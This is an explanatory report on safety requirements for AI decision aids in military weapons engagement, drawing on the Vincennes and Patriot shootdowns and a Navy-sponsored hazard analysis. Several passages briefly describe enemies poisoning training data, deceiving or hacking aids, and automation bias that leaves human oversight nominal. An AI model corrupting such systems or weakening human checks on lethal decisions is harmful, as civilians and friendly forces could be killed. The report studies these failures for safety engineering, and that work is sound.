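# Safety requirements for AI decision aids in military weapons engagement

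## What engagement decision aids do and how their safety is judged

A military decision aid, or decision support system, is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the software's outputs as analyses, recommendations and predictions. Armed forces use decision aids for supply, maintenance and forecasting as well as for combat. The gravest uses concern engagement decisions, which are decisions to use a weapon against a particular target. An aid of this kind may label an aircraft as hostile, rank targets, suggest a missile or draft an attack plan, and an officer then accepts or rejects the advice.

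Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that air defence crews have used computer aids for decades to find objects in the sky. The older aids mostly follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. One example is a formula that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. Newer aids extract statistical patterns from large data sets. This makes them useful for material that is hard to write rules for, such as satellite images, but it also makes it hard to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps. They think that in many cases the software appears to diminish the human role instead.

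### One track through the engagement chain

The engagement chain is the series of steps from detecting an object to assessing the result of an attack on it. For example, a missile battery protecting an airfield might follow these steps when a single aircraft approaches.

The battery's radar sends out pulses and receives echoes from the aircraft, as well as from hills, birds and rain. Software filters the echoes and marks where it finds objects. It then links successive detections of an object into a track, which records the object's position, height, speed and heading and has a number that operators use to refer to it. If two aircraft pass close to each other, the software can swap their tracks, so that what the crew had learned about one aircraft is assigned to the other.

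The next step is identification. Many aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies to a coded signal. A correct military reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or switched off. A decision aid therefore proposes a label based on any transponder reply, the aircraft's height and speed, and its position relative to agreed flight corridors. The American Patriot missile battery already worked this way in the 1980s, with labels that included true friend, assumed friend, unknown and hostile.

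When several tracks are on the screen, the aid can rank them by how soon each could reach the airfield and how much damage it could do there. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an aid that prioritises targets influences which potential targets its user sees at all. The aid can then match a weapon to the track. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe an output for an air defender that shows possible threats alongside the friendly units available to intercept them.

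An officer then approves or refuses the engagement under the law and the force's rules of engagement, which are its own orders on when it may fire. At this point the aid's role is mostly to present its advice. It can show only the action with the highest score, or several actions with the case for and against each. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records an expert panel at which Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies human-machine teams, preferred showing several actions because it makes the user better able to criticise the advice and catch a mistake.

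After approval, software turns the decision into a formatted order and sends it to the launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco welcome such direct links because retyping data by hand is slow and produces errors. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a direct link to the weapon also leaves less to stop a wrong output from causing harm. Once the missile has flown, sensors show whether the track has disappeared or is still approaching, and the aid can propose a verdict of hit or miss. A wrong verdict either wastes another missile on a target already hit or lets through an attacker that was missed.

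Errors pass down this chain. The approving officer sees a label, a rank and a proposed weapon, all based on the same track. If the label is wrong, the rank and the weapon will usually still fit it, so their agreement with the label is not independent evidence that it is correct.

### Seconds, minutes and days

How much checking the officer can do depends on the kind of operation. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second is overhead 200 seconds after the radar picks it up 50 kilometres away. A missile four times as fast arrives in 50 seconds. Detection, tracking, identification and the interceptor's flight all take up part of that time.

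The American cycle for planning air attacks on listed targets takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, staff spend about 24 hours developing and nominating targets, an overlapping 30 hours choosing weapons and assigning aircraft, and another six writing the detailed orders. The right weapon for attacking a building depends on whether the commander wants the building temporarily unusable, permanently unusable, or emptied of its contents. A decision aid can keep the target list current, match weapons to targets and fill in the orders.

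Dynamic targeting, as the US military calls it, falls between these two. It covers attacks on targets that were not on the list, such as a mobile missile launcher. According to *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine on countering air and missile threats, such a target is often open to attack for only minutes. In exceptional circumstances, the doctrine allows a commander to attack without the usual coordination and accept a higher risk of friendly fire.

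Mission planning is the task furthest removed from firing a weapon. It produces courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out, for example, which unit attacks which target with which weapon and when. Under *JP 3-01*, planners develop several, play each one through against the enemy's likely plans, compare the results against criteria they set beforehand, and take a recommendation to the commander. An aid can generate or score the candidates. It can also narrow the choice without anyone noticing, because the commander can choose only from the plans presented.

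More time does not by itself make an attack safe. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and in 2015 an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite both in arguing that errors persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. They also note that headquarters have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, that different commands hold different versions, and that an outdated entry can lead to an attack on civilians or friendly troops. Software that keeps one current list would remove this source of error, so a fair judgement of a decision aid has to count the errors it prevents as well as those it introduces.

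### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same mistake in a decision aid harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore conclude that decision aids need different measures against harm, which must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

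The same system can be a decision aid in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another. Patriot uses the same radar and missiles in both modes. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, while in auto-fire mode the system engages it on its own. Blanchard and Bruun therefore classify a system by how a force configures and commands it. At the panel that Woodcock recorded, Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, instead based the distinction on whether the software can connect its data processing with the use of force, whether or not a human is in the loop. Patriot meets that test even in manual mode.

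Klonowska's test is easier to apply because an inspector can check whether the program is linked to a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun's approach is more closely tied to the danger, since it can cover a program with no such link if its users approve whatever it proposes. They call such a program a de facto autonomous weapon because the operator's oversight has become nominal.

Approval becomes nominal when the person lacks time, or lacks any information that did not come from the machine. Fixing only one of these shortages may achieve nothing. An officer with ten seconds and one screen can do little but repeat what the screen shows. Ten minutes with the same screen would only let her look at the same label for longer, and she could not use a second radar and a telephone line to air traffic control if she still had only ten seconds. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, said at the same panel that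 users should cross-check the machine's output against other information and that they need time to deliberate.

Even people with enough time and information may not check a decision aid's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. How strong it is among military users, and what weakens it, are questions to settle by experiment. The bias can turn a decision aid into something close to an autonomous weapon without any change to the software or the orders. Official rules on autonomous weapons may still not apply to a system used this way. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

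### How a learned classifier fails

Many newer aids contain a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. In the airfield example, the input is a track and the categories are hostile and not hostile. Engineers build a learned classifier from training data, here a large collection of past tracks, each with its correct label. A computer adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. The program learns whatever patterns separated the two groups in the collection, including accidental ones, without anyone writing down what a hostile aircraft looks like.

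For each new track, the classifier produces a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the aid displays "hostile" when the score passes a threshold. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile only if someone has checked that about nine in ten tracks with that score were hostile, and only while conditions resemble those of the check.

A false positive is a harmless aircraft labelled hostile, and a false negative is a hostile aircraft labelled harmless. A single accuracy figure does not show how often each error occurs. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, a classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones gets almost 99 per cent of all tracks right. Yet it flags about 10 harmless aircraft, so slightly more than half of its hostile labels are wrong. This proportion rises as hostile aircraft become rarer, and most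 traffic over a busy airfield is harmless.

The figures also come from a particular test, and a model may perform differently when the data it meets in use differ from the data it was trained or tested on. This difference is called distribution shift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead photographs of Houston. It would not necessarily find them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper also cites models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Users do not always notice such a decline.

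Distribution shift is hard to avoid in war. Pilots fly lower than they did in exercises and switch off transponders, and an enemy who knows what the classifier responds to will imitate something harmless. Training data from real combat would remedy this, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns in its advice to commanders that such data are scarce.

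Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Probasco and colleagues compare it to a fair coin, where past tosses can establish the odds but not the result of the next toss. Similarly, a radar measures an aircraft's position and speed but not the pilot's intention, and the label "hostile" is partly a claim about intention.

Some recent aids use large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans in ordinary language. They can also state false information confidently and make up a justification for it, as CSET cautions, so an answer's fluency does not indicate whether it is true.

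### The law and the two-sided risk

The people who approve an attack have the same legal duties whatever software they use. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, and to cancel the attack if it proves unlawful.

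A classifier cannot fulfil these duties, because its output covers only part of what they require. Davison gave the example of software that detects the shape of a tank. Whether an attack on that tank is lawful at that moment depends on much else, including who is standing beside it. He called the machine's output a technical proxy that supports a legal judgement. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law allows people to rely on automated tools for parts of such judgements, but only within limits, though the exact terms remain in dispute.

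The three legal duties protect civilians but do little for friendly forces, such as a pilot whom the battery has mistaken for an enemy. A safety analysis has to count harm to friendly forces too, including the people on the airfield, who may be killed if the battery wrongly holds fire or engages too late.

No threshold setting for the classifier avoids this trade-off. A lower threshold may catch the tenth hostile aircraft but flag 50 harmless ones instead of 10, while a higher one reduces false alarms but lets more attackers through. Extra checking also takes time. A 20-second confirmation step uses two fifths of the time available against the fast missile in the earlier example, but almost none of the time available for a warehouse on a 72-hour target list.

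For that reason, speed, which armed forces commonly cite as a reason to buy decision aids, is a much stronger argument in air defence than in planned attack. A faster warning can save the people on the airfield. Faster approval of listed targets mainly means more attacks in the same time, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that some of those attacks will go ahead before better information about the target arrives or before anyone discovers civilians nearby. Davison wondered whether the legal requirement for human judgement in effect sets a speed limit. If it does, the limit must vary with the kind of engagement.

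### From a hazard to a checkable requirement

Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards to its causes. A mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury or damage, such as a missile battery shooting down a friendly aircraft. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, such as that aircraft being labelled as hostile. Engineers grade each possible mishap by its severity, from slight damage to many deaths, and by its probability. The two grades together determine how much effort they should put into addressing the hazard.

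With a decision aid the probability has a human factor in the middle. In simplified form:

probability of mishap = probability of a wrong hostile label × probability that the operator approves it × probability that the missile hits

If 10,000 friendly flights pass the battery during a campaign and the aid labels one in a thousand of them hostile, it makes 10 wrong recommendations. Operators who reject nine in ten of these will fire on one friendly flight, while operators who always follow the aid will fire on all ten. The danger differs by a factor of ten with the same software, so testing the classifier alone cannot establish how safe the battery is.

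A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what a system, its users or its organisation must do to keep a hazard acceptably unlikely or harmless. "The operator stays in control" is not a safety requirement, because no trial could show that a crew had failed to meet it. An operator who presses the approval button 200 times without looking satisfies it as well as one who investigates every track.

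A checkable version of the requirement specifies a condition, a limit and a test. For example, a qualified crew with no more than six tracks on the screen and at least 60 seconds to decide must refuse at least 95 per cent of recommendations to engage friendly or civilian aircraft. Examiners test this in simulator trials by planting wrong labels without warning the crew. The numbers are illustrative, and choosing them means deciding how much risk to accept. Refusing correct recommendations is also a risk, and a crew that refused everything would pass this test, so a second requirement is that the same crew must approve at least 95 per cent of correct recommendations within, say, 20 seconds.

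Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that such requirements are met. Part of it depends on the number of trials. If crews reject 59 planted errors in a row, an examiner can be 95 per cent confident that they would approve fewer than one in 20. Showing with the same confidence that they would approve fewer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 rejections in a row, in trials that are independent of one another and resemble combat. Few armed forces could run that many with real crews. Claims about very rare failures therefore need other support, such as records from real use and a design that always displays the raw radar and transponder data beside the classifier's label.

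Evidence that an aid is safe also goes out of date. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which units may use an aid, that operators who take part in lethal operations pass examinations, and that units recertify at regular intervals. Each of these measures limits use of the software to conditions that somebody has tested. The hardest case is an assistant built on a large language model that identifies units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to vehicles, all through the same text box. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to use such a tool for tasks for which nobody has validated it. A requirement for it would have to begin with a list of permitted tasks, and a trial of one task would be weak evidence about the others.

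## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Records of real use are part of the evidence for or against a decision aid, and two failures in air defence are well documented. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Neither system used machine learning, and the crews had at most a few minutes to act on what their screens showed.

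### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers that track many objects at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the shootdown, and his team reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The US Department of Defense published their report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

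Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 06:47 Greenwich time, four minutes after the Vincennes opened fire on the boats. The Airbus left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military shared with airlines. Aegis detected the plane 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Two minutes later the ship began to broadcast warnings, first on a military distress frequency and then on the civilian one, but nobody answered. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to listen.

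At 06:50 the identification supervisor reported a transponder reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced an F-14, and another operator labeled the track as one on the large screens the captain used. At about the same time one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles. Captain Will Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

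The aircraft came within 20 nautical miles of the ship at 06:52, and Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from a fighter. About a minute later the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept watch on the air picture, began reporting over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking it. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles hit the Airbus at 06:54, eight nautical miles from the ship, and killed all 290 people on board.

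The tapes contradicted the crew on almost every point.

| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude shortly before the hit | 7,800 feet and falling | About 13,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Transponder | Mode II, a military code | Only Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use |
| Path | Veering off its route to attack | Inside its airway, about 3 nautical miles from the centreline |

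The transponder error came from a separate device for querying aircraft. It displayed replies from one patch of sky, and the operator had to move that patch by hand. The supervisor selected the Airbus as it took off from Bandar Abbas, then kept the patch near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship. Aegis itself never matched a Mode II reply to the Airbus.

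The altitude error is harder to explain, because the coordinator's console showed the aircraft climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Fogarty also thought it possible that the coordinator confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Aegis did record that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreck was falling.

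Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal corridor. This false account might have gone uncorrected without the tapes. The Los Angeles Times's *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's statement with Fogarty's findings.

### How much did the errors matter?

The senior officers who reviewed the facts disagreed about this. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal, and he censured the adviser for not looking at the console in front of him. Crowe thought neither error was decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had the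 same duty to defend his ship. On Crowe's advice, the secretary of defense ordered the censure withdrawn.

Rogers's conduct counts against Crowe's view, which implies that accurate data would not have saved the airliner. Rogers let the aircraft pass his announced firing line when one piece of evidence was missing, and he fired within half a minute of hearing that it was descending. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat although the Vincennes had reported it as an F-14. His decision was easier, however, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

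### Three friendly-fire events in Iraq

In Iraq in 2003, the error came from the Patriot system itself. Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles, and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened defended areas, with eight confirmed hits and one probable. The panel also counted three friendly-fire events.

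The first was the loss of a British Tornado on the night of 22 March, as it descended through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew got no reply from the aircraft's transponder, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The published summary describes the crew launching the missile but does not name the operating mode. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol during the war as largely automatic.

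The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could send queries in encrypted Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The RAF board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, but they may have made no difference in this case, since a transponder without power cannot reply in any mode.

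After this loss, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

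Instead of a ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18C. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died while returning to his carrier. Friend-or-foe identification did not protect against the false track because there was no aircraft behind it to reply, and a real ballistic missile would not have replied either. Hawley notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a battery to get outside approval.

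In the third event, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery. According to Fox News's *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the jet, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board reports that the aircraft's crew mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. Its summary lists no deaths and does not give the battery's mode or the time available.

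Patriot's failure rate depends on whether wrongful firings are divided by chances to observe a friendly aircraft or by engagements. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, so the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot had millions of such chances. With two million chances, two wrongful firings would be a rate of one in a million. Hawley counts the same two firings among 11 engagements, a rate of 18 per cent. The rate per engagement is the one that matters to an officer deciding whether to believe a hostile label on the screen.

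### Causes and the requirements that follow

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado loss, and the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the loss had no single cause. Even so, most of the causes in both cases fall under sensing and classification, display design, links to other units, training, or doctrine.

Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A checkable requirement would set a maximum number of hostile labels per 10,000 friendly flights. Testers would run the criteria against recorded traffic that includes landing approaches and aircraft whose transponders aren't working. The F/A-18 loss also suggests requiring a second sensor,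 where one covers the area, to confirm a ballistic missile track.

The head of RAF Strike Command also recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a control authority after take-off, and that cockpit warnings cover every type of transponder failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence reported that it was carrying out the recommendations. The US Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had already performed badly in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

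The large screens on the Vincennes could show a track's position, course, speed and "F-14" label, but not its altitude in real time. To check altitude, Rogers or his adviser had to read a smaller console display, and Rogers habitually left that to others. The decision-maker's main display should therefore show altitude, whether it is rising or falling, and the source and age of the evidence behind any identity label. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider whether to put altitude on the large screens and look into making the query device follow the selected track automatically. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci then announced changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

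The F/A-18 loss shows a similar weakness in the controls. The tactical director took "ready" to mean that the launchers should prepare to fire, but in the software it authorized them to fire. A requirement could state that a change in launcher status must not fire a missile without a separate order, and that headquarters screens must show each battery's mode. Investigators also need a record of the displays. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty's team could not establish what Rogers and his adviser had done at their consoles because Aegis had kept no data that showed it.

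**Links to other units.** The battery that shot down the Tornado did not have its own communications suite, which was still in transit from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. In the Gulf, some of the crew on the Sides thought Flight 655 was an airliner, but their own ship's tactical action officer did not recall hearing this.

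One suitable requirement is that a battery without a working data link and current transponder codes must operate under tighter firing rules. The risk is that a real anti-radiation missile could arrive while the link is down. The Defense Science Board recommended better sharing of the air picture, but progress has been slow. Behrens, a US Army air-defence colonel, writes in an undated paper that the armed services still struggle to make their systems work together.

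Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats and spent little time on false alarms. Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced both the experience of its crews and the amount of training they received. Crews using any decision aid should therefore be tested with planted errors, including false tracks and friendly aircraft that transmit no identification. Fogarty similarly wanted the Navy to hold live missile exercises in which some of the drones fly like airliners and transmit the proper codes.

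The Army adopted part of this. Its courses now include incidents like those of 2003 and teach operators how to question a classification. Hawley objects that the courses are not much longer and that operators still move on before they become proficient. Similar incidents continued in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events departed from the test script.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed this guidance after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. A safety requirement for this mode would list the types of target and the traffic conditions in which automatic fire is permissible,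 and make a specific human order mandatory in all other cases.

The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 loss in 2003 by withdrawing Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later added further oversight of engagement decisions, and the Air Force still controlled Patriot's shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

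### Would better automation have prevented the deaths?

When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the crew and not on Aegis. There is a serious case for blaming the crew, because the radar data were correct and people misreported them. Software does not panic, and it would not have reported a descent that its own sensors contradicted.

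More trust in the data would have helped on the Vincennes. But the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in Kuwait already trusted the system's classification, as their training called for, and acted on it within a minute.

It is also unclear whether a more automated Vincennes would have spared the airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. To fire by itself, the system would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft that leave a partly military airfield, approach the ship and ignore warnings, and Flight 655 fits that rule. An exception for aircraft that climb along an airway while transmitting a civilian code would have saved it, but Iranian military aircraft had also used such codes and sometimes followed airways.

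A better classifier would weigh all these clues together, along with the airline timetable, and would probably make fewer mistakes. This is the best argument for the AI aids that developers now propose for the same mission. Hawley's objection is that the more reliable a system appears, the less its operators check it and the less practice they get at stepping in, though they must still handle the rare cases that the software still gets wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. He does not oppose automation itself, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that tried to control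 every shot.

Other writers also look beyond the individual operators. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, groups both cases with the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, and treats the difficulties as inherent to human-machine interaction. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. It also covers the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and a tanker. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

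In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of automated air defence, but he failed to persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training. Twelve years later a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. If the errors were that predictable, disciplining or replacing the people who made them would have left the causes in place for the next crew.

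## A hazard analysis of AI aids for air and missile defence

Hawley could predict Patriot's failures because he reasoned from the system's design and the job it left to its crew. A hazard analysis does this systematically, by listing the ways a system could cause harm before it has caused any. The US Naval Postgraduate School carried out a Navy-sponsored hazard analysis of AI decision aids in 2020 and 2021. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) concludes that such aids bring new kinds of failure whose causes may be hard to detect, predict or prevent.

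The study catalogues possible failures of aids that did not yet exist, drawing on the literature, talks with experts and imagined battles. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) supplied the most detailed part. Five master's students wrote it: two from the Missile Defense Agency, two from the Army, and a Marine Corps pilot.

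### Why learned software worried the researchers

Johnson and colleagues trace the danger to the nature of learning systems, their dependence on data, and the way they share work with people. They call learning systems non-deterministic, complex and adaptive. "Non-deterministic" can mislead, because a trained classifier with fixed parameters will usually give the same answer to the same input. But nobody can list in advance which small changes to the input will change its answer. An aid that keeps learning at sea is worse, because after a month of updates it is no longer the same software that was tested.

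Developers need data to train and check the aid, and the aid needs data to operate. The data must resemble battle conditions and be protected from enemies who want to insert false examples. In *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, Johnson (2022) asks whether any criterion exists for deciding how much training data is enough, and lists poor validation methods among the causes of failure.

Operators can trust an aid too much or too little, and Johnson and colleagues want the degree of automation to vary with the time available. Officers with time to spare would weigh the options themselves. When there is very little time, the engagement may have to run in a more automated mode. This is a reasonable way to handle a fast missile, but it removes the human check when a crew is least able to notice a mistake.

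The study separates failure modes (what goes wrong) from root causes (why it goes wrong). The failure modes include biased or uncertain predictions, operators who ignore or misunderstand the advice, and enemies who read, corrupt, jam or take over the system. Johnson's taxonomy sorts the root causes by whether they arise before or after deployment.

| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
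| Data | Missing or rare situations, bias, wrong labels, poor collection and validation | Uncertain or corrupted sensor data |
| Model | Too simple to fit its training examples, unsuited to the problem, or trained towards the wrong goal | Prediction errors, poor results on new examples, situations too complex for it |
| Operators | None listed | Unexplained outputs, misplaced trust, mistakes in use |
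| Enemies | Corrupted training data | Hacking, deception, false data |

A model trained towards the wrong goal is the least obvious of these. Training minimises a single number, the loss. If the loss counts every wrong answer equally, the finished model will give no more weight to a missed attacker than to a false alarm, regardless of how its users rank the two errors.

The empty cell is a real gap. The Army cut Patriot crews' training in the years before the 2003 shootdowns, and inspecting the data or model would not have revealed that decision about people. Johnson and colleagues also list trust problems and operator errors as both failure modes and root causes. An analyst who finds a crew ignoring its aid can't tell from the taxonomy whether to stop there or look for a deeper cause, such as earlier errors by the aid.

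### A missile, a swarm and two aids that disagree

Cruz and colleagues first divided a generic engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the kill. They found 30 safety concerns in it, from failing to detect a threat to recording a miss as a hit. They then wrote three scenarios and drew a fault tree for each. A fault tree starts with a mishap and traces it back to the hazards that could lead to it, then to the failures that could produce each hazard. The team graded each failure on five-point scales for likelihood and impact, and combined the two grades into a low, moderate or high risk.

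In their first scenario, an intercontinental missile, probably with a nuclear warhead, is flying towards the United States. Officers work out a response from their standing procedures, and an AI aid works out a different one. The officers distrust the aid and hesitate, so the interceptors launch too late or not at all, and the warhead hits its target. Cruz and colleagues rate this failure to decide in time as high risk, with high likelihood and critical impact. They propose training, a required reaction time, and an up-to-date concept of operations (the document that sets out how the force plans to fight) for both the crew and the aid.

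A common set of rules would remove one source of disagreement. The reaction time is more doubtful, because it could push officers into accepting the aid's advice unchecked, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. Cruz and colleagues treat distrust mainly as a fault to reduce, but the officers' role is to distrust the aid's recommendation when it is wrong.

The likelihood of a late decision is graded high on the grounds that, in this scenario, the leaders have already reached a different answer from the aid's. The grade therefore describes how likely a late decision is once a disagreement has arisen. The likelihood that a disagreement arises and leads to a late decision would be lower, because it also depends on how often disagreements occur.

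In the second scenario, an Aegis destroyer is in contested waters. Drone swarms have approached it before, but only to observe it. The aid has learned what a swarm looks like only from those harmless encounters. When a smaller swarm approaches, the aid does not classify it as a threat and makes no recommendation, and the swarm attacks the ship.

The root cause here is a data set that contains no attacks. Cruz and colleagues call the resulting failure "meaningless patterns used", because the model has linked harmlessness to unrelated features. They rate the risk high, with medium-high likelihood and critical impact. To mitigate it, they propose proper programming and updates, together with studies of how friendly forces behave. They rate a related failure, outdated data on enemy tactics, as moderate and call for updates at least monthly.

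Updates could make this failure worse. If the only swarms that the ship meets are surveillance drones, each month's new data will contain more harmless swarms and strengthen the false pattern. Cruz and colleagues note that an enemy could exploit this by sending harmless drones until the aid has learned to ignore them, then sending armed ones that look the same. To correct the pattern, the updates would have to include attacks that the ship has never seen, either simulated or recorded in wars fought by others.

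In the students' third scenario, Patriot, the longer-range THAAD missile system and American fighters defend an airfield and a nearby city. Bombers launch cruise missiles from beyond the range of the local radars. More distant radars detect the attack, and a strategic aid, which plans for the whole region, recommends dealing with the bombers. The airfield's aid gives priority to the cruise missiles instead. Neither aid has a rule for handling conflicts with the other, so one of the threats goes unanswered and the base is hit.

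Cruz and colleagues rate the lack of a protocol for disagreement as high risk, with medium-high likelihood and critical impact. They propose programming the aids with algorithms that find the best plan from everyone's information, under requirements agreed between the armed services. This assumes there is one best plan. Aids with identical information may still differ because one is meant to save the airfield tonight and the other to destroy bombers that could come back tomorrow. Choosing between those aims is a command decision, and better software can at most present the choice clearly.

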